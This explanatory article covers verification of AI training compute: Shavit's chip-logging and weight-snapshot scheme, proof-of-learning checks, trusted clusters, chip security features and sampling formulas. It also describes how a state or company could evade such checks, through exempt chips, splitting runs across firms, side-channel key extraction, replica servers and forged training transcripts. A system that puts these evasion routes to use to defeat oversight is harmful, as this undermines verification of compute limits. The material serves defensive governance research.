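# Per-chip and per-facility inspection for verifying AI training compute

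## What is being inspected, and what are the two ways to do it?

Verifying AI training compute means checking a company's or state's claims about how much computation it has used to train AI models. Governments that agreed to limit or report the largest training runs would need such checks to avoid relying on each other's word. Proposals call for inspectors either to sample individual chips from an owner's stock and examine each one, usually in a laboratory, or to visit the data centres where the chips run and examine the site. As checks on training, both methods are still mostly at the proposal stage. Export-control officials already visit sites, but they check whether chips are at the locations listed in their paperwork.

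### What training needs, and what an outsider can see of it

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, and training adjusts them step by step until the model's output fits the training data. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on real numbers). The work runs on AI chips, which are specialised data-centre processors such as Nvidia's H100. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses a round figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the H100, which gives 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip per day. The paper also lists a projection of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP for training a model with a trillion weights. At that speed, the run would take about 1.47 million chip-days, or some 4,000 chips for a year or 16,000 for three months. These figures assume that the chips are never idle. Real chips are idle some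 of the time, so a real run needs more chip-days.

The chips also need very fast links between them. A large model's weights do not fit into one chip's memory, so developers give each chip a slice, and the chips have to exchange results constantly during training. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other chips, while the gaming card that Shavit compares it with can exchange 64. Researchers have found ways to train over slower links, but training is then substantially slower and more expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, calls a use of compute "large-scale" when it takes thousands of high-end chips over multiple months, and notes that the leading developers were already near hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. According to the paper, a Verifier would count chips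 because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that an owner can hide them easily.

A large training run has a large physical footprint, but the footprint looks much the same whatever the chips are doing. Shavit points out that training a model for a socially useful purpose takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in the code and the data. The same chips also run climate simulations and serve finished models to users. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably find data centres of about 10 megawatts or more, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but this only locates the building. Instruments at the perimeter reveal a little more. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes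 power draw, heat and network traffic as "some clues" to what goes on inside. Power draw alone, however, can't show whether a site that ran at full power for three months trained one model above the limit or fifty below it.

Shavit compares the problem to uranium enrichment. The same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or, if run for longer and in a different configuration, bomb material, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors inside enrichment plants.

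### The Prover, the Verifier and a chain of records

Papers on the subject borrow the terms Prover and Verifier from computer security. The Prover must show that it followed the rules, and the Verifier checks whether it did. The Prover may be a company answering to its regulator or a state answering to another state. Shavit assumes that the Prover is a "covert adversary", meaning that it would gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant.

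Under that assumption, the Verifier needs only a good enough chance of detecting cheating and doesn't have to make it impossible. A refusal to hand over a chip also counts as evidence, much as it would in a financial audit. The assumption leaves out a state that would accept discovery once it had the finished model. Against such a state, early warning matters more than eventual certainty. Shavit's design partly addresses this by letting the Verifier set its alarm at a fraction of the limit and sample chips on a rolling basis, so as to catch a run before it finishes.

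His framework asks for three things:

- Chips keep records. At random moments each chip saves a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory (a weight snapshot).
- The owner explains the records by producing the history of the training run behind each one (a training transcript).
- A register of chips and their owners ensures that no chip is missing.

A Prover that wants to carry out a forbidden run has to use chips the Verifier knows about, because the register leaves out no large stock of chips. Those chips record what they are doing. If the Prover suppresses the records, it must do so on every chip in the run, and random inspection will sooner or later pick one of them. If it hands over records with a false history, the Verifier's tests should detect this, and if the history is true, the Verifier can see the violation in it.

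A Prover can evade verification if any one link fails, and Shavit presents the links as open problems. When he wrote, nobody had a proven method for telling a true training history from a forged one. Chipmakers had also already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that the records depend on.

### Why someone has to handle the chip

In principle, the chips could send their records to the Verifier over a network, together with an attestation, a signed statement about which software the chip is running. Shavit thinks this might deter most Provers. It probably would not stop a determined one, because the owner has unlimited physical access to the chip, and hardware security specialists generally accept that such access can defeat these protections. Baker and colleagues give the example of a graduate student with a laptop who in 2020 broke an Intel security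 module that had a high security certification. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that once an attacker has extracted a chip's secret key, other chips can be made to pass as that chip.

Inspecting the chip helps because, according to Shavit, most hardware attacks cause damage that an owner could hardly hide from a later examination, especially if the packaging shows signs of tampering. His argument rests on how such attacks usually work, and he reports no trial on AI chips. He also lists side-channel attacks as a danger. These can recover a key from a chip's timing or power use without opening the chip, so they might leave no evidence for an inspector to find.

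Shavit proposes two ways for the Verifier to inspect a randomly selected chip. An inspector can visit the facility that holds it, which may be cheaper when several selected chips are there. Or the owner can send the chip to a neutral inspection site. Staff can generally remove the servers that hold AI chips easily, and can take out storage and other sensitive parts before shipping. Shavit expects Provers who worry about security to prefer shipping, because it keeps foreign inspectors out of their data centres.

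### Selection and place are separate choices

In both of Shavit's options, the Verifier selects a chip, and the options differ only in where it is examined. Discussions of "chip inspection" versus "site inspection" tend to confuse the choice of what to inspect with the choice of where to examine it, although the two are fairly easy to separate in the proposals.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, could pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. This method selects individual chips and examines them off-site, though embassy staff would mainly check the chips' identity because they would not have a laboratory. The paper also describes on-site inspections, in which officials choose a data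 centre and compare its chips with the inventory. Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras.

The remaining combination is to choose a site and take hardware away from it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes an audit level that combines short-notice visits with destructive testing of hardware samples, which would normally need a laboratory. The researchers who defined that level say it is not yet technically or organisationally feasible, whereas the same survey rates physical inspection of sites alone as deployable now.

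| | Examined in place | Examined at a laboratory or other outside site |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip selected** | An inspector travels to the facility that holds the sampled chip (Shavit) | The owner sends the sampled chip to a neutral site (Shavit) or an embassy (Avellar and Grunewald) |
| **Site selected** | Inspectors count chips, check serial numbers and install cameras (Scher and Thiergart; Avellar and Grunewald) | Inspectors remove hardware samples for destructive testing (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) |

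In a per-chip regime (the upper row), the Verifier selects individual chips and judges each by its own records and physical condition, usually at a laboratory. In a per-facility regime (the lower row), the Verifier selects sites and judges each by what inspectors and their instruments find there. Inspectors on a site visit may well pull out a few chips at random, as Avellar and Grunewald recommend, but the regime is still per-facility because the chips serve as evidence about the site.

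The method of selection determines which list the Verifier needs beforehand, since it needs a register of chips to draw chips at random and a list of sites to draw sites. Where the inspection happens determines who has to let whom in and who controls the conditions of the examination. Avellar and Grunewald discuss a 2026 US indictment that shows why control of the conditions matters. Prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, and that the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for the missing equipment during an inspection. Moving the chip elsewhere, such as to an embassy, does not remove this danger by itself, because the owner could send a replica. Someone at the destination has to test whether the chip is genuine.

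### Compute, data and abilities

A serial-number check shows where a chip is but not what it has computed. Verifying compliance with a rule on training requires more evidence, and the amount depends on what the rule limits.

If the rule limits total compute, the Verifier needs to add up the compute used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls signed measurements of this kind "compute accounting". Scher and Thiergart describe how an owner could use such figures to account for all its chip-hours and argue that the ones the Verifier has not confirmed are too few for a forbidden run. In an invented example, 10,000 H100s over 90 days provide 900,000 chip-days. If the Verifier has confirmed that 880,000 went to permitted work, the other 20,000 amount to at most 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at Shavit's rate, well below a limit of 10²⁵. But six such sites could reach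 the limit by pooling their remainders, so the total has to cover every site that might take part.

Checking a rule on training data requires a person or an agreed program to examine the data. Shavit's example is checking whether a text collection contains code for attacking computer systems. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers rules that limit synthetic data, which inspectors could check by running detectors of AI-written text over the training set. It also considers giving inspectors all the code used in training on monitored clusters. Data and code are among a developer's most closely guarded secrets, so these checks require far more trust, or far better technology for protecting confidentiality, than counting chip-hours does.

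If the rule concerns what the model can do, the Verifier must test the model itself and be sure that it has the right model. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of such tests is at an early stage, so even a perfectly secure test might not show whether the model has the property in question. Shavit's framework is meant to serve all three kinds of rule, since an authentic training history includes the data, the settings and the resulting model. A power meter in a data centre can help only with rules about the total amount of compute.

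Total compute is thus the least intrusive of the three to verify, but the crudest. Shavit concedes that extrapolations from compute do not reliably predict a model's practical abilities. A limit on compute also does not address small models that cause harm or copies of already-trained large models.

### Domestic oversight and checks between rival states

A government that checks its own companies can fine them, prosecute them and order them to keep records, powers that a foreign government lacks. In China, binding rules on public AI services already provide for regulators to inspect training data and algorithms, according to the technology analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express (*Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*). No court enforces one state's inspection of another. Export controls fall between these two cases, because the US claims legal authority over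 American chips abroad but may need the host government's cooperation to inspect them.

The opponent is also stronger, because a state may command the companies, the data centres and perhaps the chip designer. Shavit notes that a state could order several firms to lend a small share of their chips to one run, which would leave less evidence at each firm, and a chipmaker working with the state could build a way around the records into the chip's own software. Scher and Thiergart assume that states might spend billions of dollars on evasion. They want verification to make cheating several orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a forbidden run take more than a hundred times as long. Each side also has reason to fear that the other's inspectors will steal its secrets. Still, states have accepted intrusive checks before. Under the START treaties on nuclear arms, Russia allowed random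 American inspections of its missiles in return for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

Nothing comparable exists for AI. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Experts interviewed for Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two governments might set up a way to notify each other of dangerous incidents, but did not expect them to discuss comprehensive AI governance.

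## What must a chip record for an inspection to work?

An inspector can learn what a chip was computing two months earlier only if the chip kept a record while it worked and the record lasts until someone reads it. Shavit's framework includes a logging scheme for this. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classifies it as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

### From a random pause to a stored hash

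The scheme relies on the chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs beneath whatever program the owner has loaded. It has four steps:

1. At a random moment, the firmware raises an interrupt, which briefly freezes the chip.
2. It copies the model weights in the chip's memory to the host CPU, the ordinary processor that directs the chip. This copy is the weight snapshot, and the owner keeps it on its own storage. Since a large model is spread over many chips, the snapshot contains only one slice of it.
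3. The firmware computes a hash of the same weights. Anyone can compute a hash from the data, but nobody can feasibly find different data that give the same hash.
4. The firmware puts the hash where the owner can't alter it, either in non-volatile memory on the chip that only the firmware can write to, or on a server that the Verifier trusts.

The Verifier can later ask for the weights behind a given hash, and only the original snapshot will match. Until then the owner has disclosed nothing useful about its model.

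The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when the next snapshot was due could have harmless weights in memory at that moment. Shavit's calculations use an average of 0.1 snapshots per chip per day. The probability that a chip has saved at least one snapshot after T days of work is then 1 − e^(−0.1T), which is 63% after ten days and 95% after thirty. A higher rate would catch shorter jobs but slow training, because the chips in a run work in step and a pause on one may hold up the rest. Even at 0.1 a day, a run on 10,000 chips would have 1,000 pauses a day, or one every 86 seconds. Shavit therefore wants the lowest rate that still leaves reliable evidence of a large run.

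Where a chip stores its records affects where it can be inspected. Working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so records kept only there would be lost if the chip were unplugged and shipped to a laboratory. Baker and colleagues do consider keeping records in working memory, provided the chip never loses power. The chip's software would have to show that power had not been lost, for instance by returning a password that the Verifier supplied when the chip started up. This approach might suit inspectors who visit a running data centre.

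Storing the hashes in non-volatile memory avoids the problem and takes little space. At 32 bytes per hash, a common length, five years of snapshot hashes at Shavit's rate would fill about six kilobytes. Baker and colleagues also suggest storing just a running count of the records, possibly by burning tiny fuses on the chip, so that the Verifier would notice if the owner handed over too few records.

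If the hashes go to a server instead, the chip signs each one and waits for an acknowledgement before it resumes work. A laboratory would then need the chip only to confirm its identity and check it for tampering. But the chip needs an outside connection, which some secure data centres do not allow. Shavit recommends storing the hashes on the chip in those data centres.

Finding the weights is harder, since training programs put them in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests saving a copy of the running program with each snapshot, so that the Verifier can work out afterwards where the weights were. A more invasive option is to let the chip run only programs that a server the Verifier trusts has checked and signed, much as Apple's App Store does for phones.

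Baker and colleagues propose a fuller record, called a workload certificate. At the start of a job, the owner declares whether it is training and where the weights and data will be, and the chip's system software checks the declaration and signs a certificate. Each certificate can also state how many chip-hours the job took, so a missing certificate would leave some hours unexplained. Developers have released a limited version as open-source software. Checking the declarations when an owner has disguised its weights or data remains an open research problem, according to the working paper.

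### The hardware features behind the record

The record is only as reliable as the firmware that writes it, and the owner controls the machine that runs that firmware. Shavit's scheme therefore depends on several features that the chipmaker has to build in.

| Feature | What it does | Why the record needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Burned-in identity | Fixes a serial number in the chip at manufacture | The inspector can confirm that this is the chip the Verifier selected |
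| Secure boot | Lets the chip start only with approved, signed firmware | The owner can't substitute firmware that keeps no log |
| Anti-rollback protection | Blocks a return to older firmware | Older versions have valid signatures but no logging |
| Private signing key | Lets the chip sign messages with a key the owner can't read | The Verifier can tell the chip's own records from imitations |
| Firmware-only storage | Keeps the owner's programs from writing to the log | The owner can't edit or erase hashes |

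The firmware must also be able to interrupt the chip, read its memory and use its processor to compute the hash. Nvidia has already used a similar firmware mechanism to limit customers' cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards.

An owner could put off installing the right firmware until shortly before an inspection, so Shavit proposes that chips attest at an earlier date that they have installed it. Baker and colleagues add that hardware often lets the owner switch off secure boot. They suggest removing that option through a firmware update, or building in a counter that goes up whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware. In their view, secure boot can be breakable as long as it is tamper-evident, so that a later physical examination would reveal interference.

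### What current chips offer

Nvidia's chips are the best documented. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100 has keys fused into it at manufacture, a secure boot process that checks for signed firmware, and attestation reports that a protected CPU can verify. These are part of Nvidia's Confidential Computing feature, which lets cloud customers run programs on rented machines without the cloud company seeing their data.

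*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100's version leaves the chip's main memory and the fast links between chips unprotected, and that the B100, from Nvidia's following Blackwell generation, adds encryption for both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the links between several chips and in which each chip releases its session keys only after passing attestation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still treats the lack of support for multi-chip jobs as the central limitation, which looks out of date given that system. A frontier training run would need the same protection across thousands of chips.

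Even on Blackwell, attestation identifies the software that the machine loaded at launch but does not record what the chip then computed, so someone would still have to write the logging firmware.

Much less is public about the other makers. Baker and colleagues list Google, Huawei and the British firm Graphcore alongside Nvidia as companies that have built or announced some form of Confidential Computing, but don't say which have built it and which have only announced it. Shavit reported in 2023 that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to adopt Caliptra, an openly published design for a root of trust, the small circuit that holds a chip's keys and checks the first software to run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes AMD's own confidential-computing technology as performing attestation mainly on the CPU rather than the AI chip. None of these sources shows that any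 maker's chips have all the features in the table.

### How a hash becomes evidence

A slice of weights can identify the training run that produced it, although it means little by itself because the Verifier doesn't know the rest of the model or even how large it is. Training is nearly deterministic, so the same settings, random seed and sequence of data lead to almost the same weights. Two different runs will practically never produce the same slice by chance, because there are so many possible slices. Shavit calculates that there are far more than 2 to the power of a million, even if each weight is rounded to a single bit.

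The owner explains the fingerprint by supplying a training transcript with three parts: the settings and random seed, the training data in the order it was used, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model saved during training. The owner must do this for every snapshot the Verifier draws, including those from small experiments, because the Verifier can't tell from a slice whether it came from a large run or a small one.

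The Verifier could in theory check a transcript by repeating the entire run, but this would take as much compute as the original. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed a test that needs less compute, called proof-of-learning. The Verifier picks several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, k training steps apart, using a rule of thumb in Jia and colleagues' version and random selection in Baker and colleagues' proposal. For each pair, the Verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, Wᵢ, trains it on the listed data for k steps, and compares the result, W′ᵢ₊ₖ, with the checkpoint that the owner reported, Wᵢ₊ₖ. The segment passes if the distance between the two, ‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖, is below a small tolerance ε.

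The check needs a tolerance because chips produce slightly different rounding errors each time, and the differences grow as training goes on. If the tolerance is too tight, honest owners fail, and if it is too loose, false transcripts pass. *SciCheck* (2026) gives a practical rule for setting it. The error of a segment is the distance between the re-run weights and the reported ones, divided by the distance the weights moved during the re-run. The verifier first measures this error on honest training segments of its own, then sets the tolerance at a chosen multiple of the largest error, with a fixed minimum. For example, if the largest honest error is 1% and the multiple is three, a reported segment that is off by 2% passes, and one that is off by 5% causes the whole transcript to fail. The segments to be tested are drawn using random numbers that become known only after the trainer has committed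 to its records, so the trainer can't prepare just those segments.

Random checks reliably find widespread falsification but often miss isolated cases. If 1% of the segments are false, 300 random draws will include at least one false segment about 95% of the time. If 0.1% are false, that falls to about 26%. Baker and colleagues therefore want tests that take little compute to be run on every segment, in addition to full re-runs of a few.

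### The trusted cluster

An owner will not hand its data and weights to a rival's inspectors, so Shavit proposes running the checks on a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both parties trust and that is disconnected from outside networks. The owner first reports only hashes of its transcript. Later it loads the real transcript onto the cluster, where software checks that it matches the hashes, re-runs the chosen segments and tests the model and data against the agreed rules. The Verifier learns whether the transcript passed.

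Baker and colleagues split the work of securing the cluster between the Verifier and the Prover. The Verifier supplies and operates the machines so that it can trust the results. The Prover guards the rooms around them and controls everything that leaves, so that only the agreed information gets out.

A re-run matches the original most closely on the same type of chip, but a Verifier may suspect that chips designed in a rival state contain hidden functions. An expert interviewed for the working paper estimated that imitating an AI chip in software costs around 10,000 times as much as using the real one, which makes it practical only for very small tests. The paper suggests that the Prover could convert its code to run on the Verifier's hardware, and the Verifier could check that the results roughly agree.

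Confidential Computing might serve some of the same purposes without a separate cluster. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety evaluations. Testing models among cooperating partners, as that pilot did, is much easier than checking a training history that one side may have forged.

### The harder problem of proving the true history

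Jia and colleagues had disputes over ownership in mind, in which a forger has the finished model and perhaps the data but never carried out the training. Shavit's Prover did carry out the training. It knows the true transcript, may want the Verifier to accept a different one, and might spend more on the forgery than the run itself cost. He therefore defines a stricter standard, proof-of-training-transcript. A protocol meets it if:

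- it accepts a true transcript with a probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small;
- the Verifier's check takes at most a time J;
- no method that runs in less than a time F can turn the true transcript into a substantially different one that passes with a probability above 1 − δ₂.

"Substantially different" means the data or settings differ by more than a fixed amount. The Verifier wants J to be small and F to be large enough that forgery isn't worth the expense.

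No protocol has yet been proven to meet this standard. Proof-of-learning relies on heuristics, and researchers have published false transcripts that pass its original tests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described such protocols as nascent in 2026.

The Verifier has some advantages. The firmware can log a hash of the settings and the data order before training begins. At that point the owner doesn't know which weights a random snapshot will capture, so it can't commit to a false history that leads to them. The Verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. Baker and colleagues point out that if the Verifier has accounted for nearly all of the owner's chip-hours, the owner has little computing power left for forgeries, which brings the task closer to ordinary proof-of-learning.

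Reinforcement learning weakens the first of these advantages. In online reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data during training, so the developer can't commit to a data order at the start. Shavit saw no obvious way around this in 2023, and Baker and colleagues raise a similar difficulty with tests that need a random data order. The gap grows as developers devote a larger share of their compute to this kind of training.

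### Research since 2023

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed two tests that fit most current training methods. In one, the trainer commits in advance to the random seed. In the other, the Verifier checks whether a checkpoint really followed the data listed before it, using the fact that a model temporarily performs unusually well on data it has just seen. In their experiments, the tests caught all the forgeries then known from the proof-of-learning literature. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites work showing that nobody can reliably tell from a large finished model whether a particular record was in its training data. This is less of a problem for the second test, which uses checkpoints saved soon after the model saw the data. Baker and colleagues caution, however, that the experiments so far are limited and that new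 kinds of forgery remain possible.

The problem of tolerance may also be solvable, at least for small models. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained at a higher precision than they needed, rounded the intermediate results and passed the rounding decisions to the auditor. This produced identical weights on three different types of Nvidia chip, so the auditor needed no tolerance. The larger of their two models had 117 million weights, and a model with a trillion weights would be about 8,500 times as large.

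*OVIG* (2026) addresses how much to store. It divides a run of N steps into intervals of s steps and has the trainer commit to the model's state at each boundary. A run of a million steps requires 1,001 saved states with intervals of 1,000 steps and 10,001 with intervals of 100, but the shorter intervals cut the work of each re-run to a tenth. Storage matters because, according to Shavit, a single checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes. *Training Witnesses* (2026) combines re-running with attestation. It first checks that the record came from a known build of the software, then that the final model belongs to that record, and finally that the sampled updates match the declared training method. The first check loses much of its value if the hardware signing the attestation isn't secure.

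A purely mathematical proof of training would remove the need for a trusted cluster. Zero-knowledge proofs let one party prove that a computation was correct without revealing its contents. Training is hard to prove this way because the proof has to cover the gradients (the corrections to each weight), the optimizer's running state and the random sampling of data as well as the model itself, as *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* explains. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving the full training process takes a prohibitive amount of computation for Transformer models, which include today's large language models. It proves claims about the finished model instead. For the operations it covered, producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The computation needed for a proof doesn't depend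 on how many steps the training took, which keeps it small but also suggests that the method can't show how much compute went into the model. Re-running segments of the training therefore remains the more relevant approach for a limit on training compute.

### Other workloads, allied chipmakers and older chips

Shavit found no straightforward way for the firmware to tell training from other work AI chips do, such as climate modelling. He concedes that until someone finds one, some chips must be exempt from logging, and the guarantee covers only the chips that the Prover agrees to have monitored. This is a serious weakness, since a Prover hiding a forbidden training run would naturally use the exempt chips.

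This problem has partial remedies. A chip that serves a finished model to users also holds weights in memory, so the Verifier can check its snapshots in much the same way. For physics simulations, Baker and colleagues suggest re-running the computation between two saved states, as with training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers using measurements such as power use and network traffic recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested them on owners who disguise their work.

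The chipmaker presents a different problem because it writes the firmware and holds the keys that approve it. If it works with the Prover, a valid signature proves very little. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to revoke the chipmaker's keys and have a Verifier approve firmware instead. Openly published designs such as Caliptra would help outsiders look for hidden functions, but the Verifier would still have to confirm that the published circuit controls the chip and is not a decoy. This would require taking apart a random sample of chips and comparing them with the design.

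The third difficulty is chips already sold without the necessary features. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, though many of these are newer models with at least some of the features. If a chip can't attest to its own firmware, Shavit suggests permanently attaching it to a host CPU that can, and letting the CPU manage the logging. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether checks from outside the chip could cover every older model.

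### How far the hardware can be trusted

Baker and colleagues are doubtful about the security features in current and next-generation AI chips, and call the industry's record "mixed at best". Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Leading AI chips, including Nvidia's, lack a separate module devoted only to security, which many of the experts Baker and colleagues interviewed recommended. Companies also rarely invite outside laboratories to test their products, and Nvidia had no programme that paid researchers for reporting flaws.

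Some causes of weak chip security are hard to remove. Security features can slow a chip, and chipmakers compete on speed. In a check between the United States and China, the Verifier may trust neither the designer nor the factory, and the Prover controls the building where the chips run. A hardware flaw usually can't be repaired after manufacture. However, some products, such as the iPhone, have become much harder to break into, and existing chip features might turn out to be good enough. Assessments from 2025 and 2026, by Baker and colleagues and in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, indicate that attestation on today's chips is adequate for commercial cloud services but not yet dependable against a state that has physical possession of the machine.

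Per-chip inspection therefore has to combine the signed log with a physical examination. Baker and colleagues also consider checks that don't rely on the chip's own features, such as network taps and power sensors.

### How soon better features could arrive

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites estimates from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues that the chip-level mechanisms treaty verification most needs would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If chipmakers had started when the survey appeared in April 2026, the chips would come into widespread use between late 2031 and early 2034. An agreement reached before then would have to rely largely on chips that lack the new mechanisms.

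Some functions could reach existing chips sooner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* says some mechanisms may need only new firmware or drivers if the chip already has secure boot or a protected execution environment. The H100 has built-in counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, which chipmakers could adapt to measure training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates using these counters as the cheapest way to meter compute on the chip, but also the weakest against an owner who wants to cheat, because they were designed for debugging and are accessible through the firmware. An update also can't add a missing key or storage that only firmware can access, or fix a flaw in the start-up code that many chips keep in read-only memory.

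## How many chips or sites must be inspected?

Even if every chip keeps a reliable record, a Verifier can't read every record. It has to examine enough chips to find at least one from any forbidden run, and Shavit derives a formula for that number. The number depends mainly on the share of the owner's chips that the run occupies. If a run uses one chip in twenty, a few dozen random draws will usually include one of its chips. A year-long run of 10²⁵ FLOP, hidden among all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, would use about one chip in 63,000, so catching it would take about 153,000 draws.

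### Shavit's formula

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Shavit's calculations |
|---|---|---|
| H | Size of the run, in FLOP | Varies |
| a | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ (an H100) |
| C | Number of chips in the stock | 1,000 to 10 million |
| T | Length of the run, in days | 365 |
| Tₘ | Monitoring period, in days | 30 |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
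| p | Probability of detection that the Verifier wants | 0.9 |

The monitoring period, Tₘ, is the number of days between rounds of sampling. The Verifier also wants to catch a run within Tₘ days of its end.

The run takes H/a chip-days, so finishing it in T days requires at least H/(aT) chips. A chip drawn at random from the stock of C chips therefore has at least an H/(aTC) chance of being one of them.

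The chip must also hold a snapshot from the run. After Tₘ days of work on the run, it holds one with probability q = 1 − e^(−fTₘ), which is 95% with the values above. A chip that has worked on the run for longer is more likely to hold one, so the formula slightly overstates the number of draws needed for long runs.

A single draw therefore exposes the run with probability Hq/(aTC). If the Verifier draws s chips in each monitoring period, it makes sT/Tₘ draws over the whole run, and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − Hq/(aTC)) to the power of sT/Tₘ. The Verifier wants this to be no more than 1 − p. Solving for s gives

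s ≥ (Tₘ/T) × ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − Hq/(aTC)).

PaLM, a Google language model, took 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. One H100 would need about 29,600 days to do that much work, so a year-long run of that size would use 82 chips. If the owner has 100,000 chips, each draw has about a 0.08% chance of exposing the run. The Verifier needs 2,980 draws over the year, or about 245 a month.

When the run uses only a small share of the stock, the second logarithm is almost equal to −Hq/(aTC), and the formula simplifies to

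samples per year ≈ ln(1/(1 − p)) × 365aC/(Hq).

The term 365aC/H is the number of forbidden runs that the whole stock could complete in a year if it did nothing else. With Shavit's values, the number of samples required each year is about 2.4 times this, so a stock that could complete 1,000 forbidden runs a year requires about 2,400 samples.

The other settings matter less than the size of the run. Raising the probability of detection from 90% to 99% doubles the number of draws. Shortening the monitoring period from 30 days to a week nearly doubles it too, because only half the chips in the run would have a snapshot by then. Taking snapshots more often would barely reduce the number of draws, since 95% of the chips already have one after 30 days. Taking them a tenth as often would multiply the number of draws by 3.7.

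Under the formula, Shavit promises detection only for runs of at least 2H FLOP. A snapshot from the first H FLOP doesn't prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped right afterwards, but every snapshot after that point is incriminating. The Verifier can also cover runs between H and 2H by halving H and investigating any run that passes the halfway mark, but it must then sample twice as many chips. Shavit suggests that missing a smaller violation may have limited consequences, because scaling research indicates that extra compute improves a model only logarithmically at best.

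### Results for past and projected models

Shavit calculated the number of samples needed for several models and three stock sizes. The Chinchilla rows are projections for models with 280 billion, one trillion and ten trillion weights.

| Training run | FLOP | H100s needed to finish in a year | Samples a year, 1,000 chips | Samples a year, 100,000 chips | Samples a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
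| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 412,000 | – | – | 58 |

A dash means the stock is too small to complete the run within a year. The original caption gives T = 30 days, but the figures match a 365-day run with a 30-day monitoring period. This makes a difference only when the run uses much of the stock. For PaLM and 1,000 chips, for example, a 30-day run would need about 10 samples a year instead of 29.

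Within each row, the Verifier examines a nearly constant share of the stock of chips each year. That share is about 24% for GPT-3 and 0.06% for Chinchilla-1T.

### Longer runs and more chips

Training on fewer chips for longer does little to help an owner avoid detection. Each draw is less likely to include one of those chips, but the Verifier gets more rounds of sampling before the run ends. Shavit calculated that for runs stretched up to a hundredfold and using up to a fifth of the stock, the probability of detection fell by less than 5%. In his worst case, it drops from 90% to about 87%, and the owner has to wait a hundred times as long for its model.

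The opposite strategy uses many chips briefly, so that most never save a snapshot. Shavit proves that this makes detection more likely, because the same number of chip-days produces the same expected number of snapshots, spread over more chips. If a run takes 3,000 chip-days and uses 100 chips for 30 days, about 95 chips end up with a snapshot. If it uses 1,000 chips for three days, about 259 do. However, a fast run finishes before the Verifier has sampled many chips. The Verifier can still detect the run later from the records on the chips, but by then the owner has its model.

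### The chip stock in 2026

Shavit's largest example, from 2023, is a worldwide stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. He meant it to represent the world after several more years of growth. He calculates that inspectors would need roughly 232,000 samples a year to catch a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in that stock. The short formula gives the same figure for the 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of Chinchilla-280B, and 229,000 for exactly 10²⁵ FLOP.

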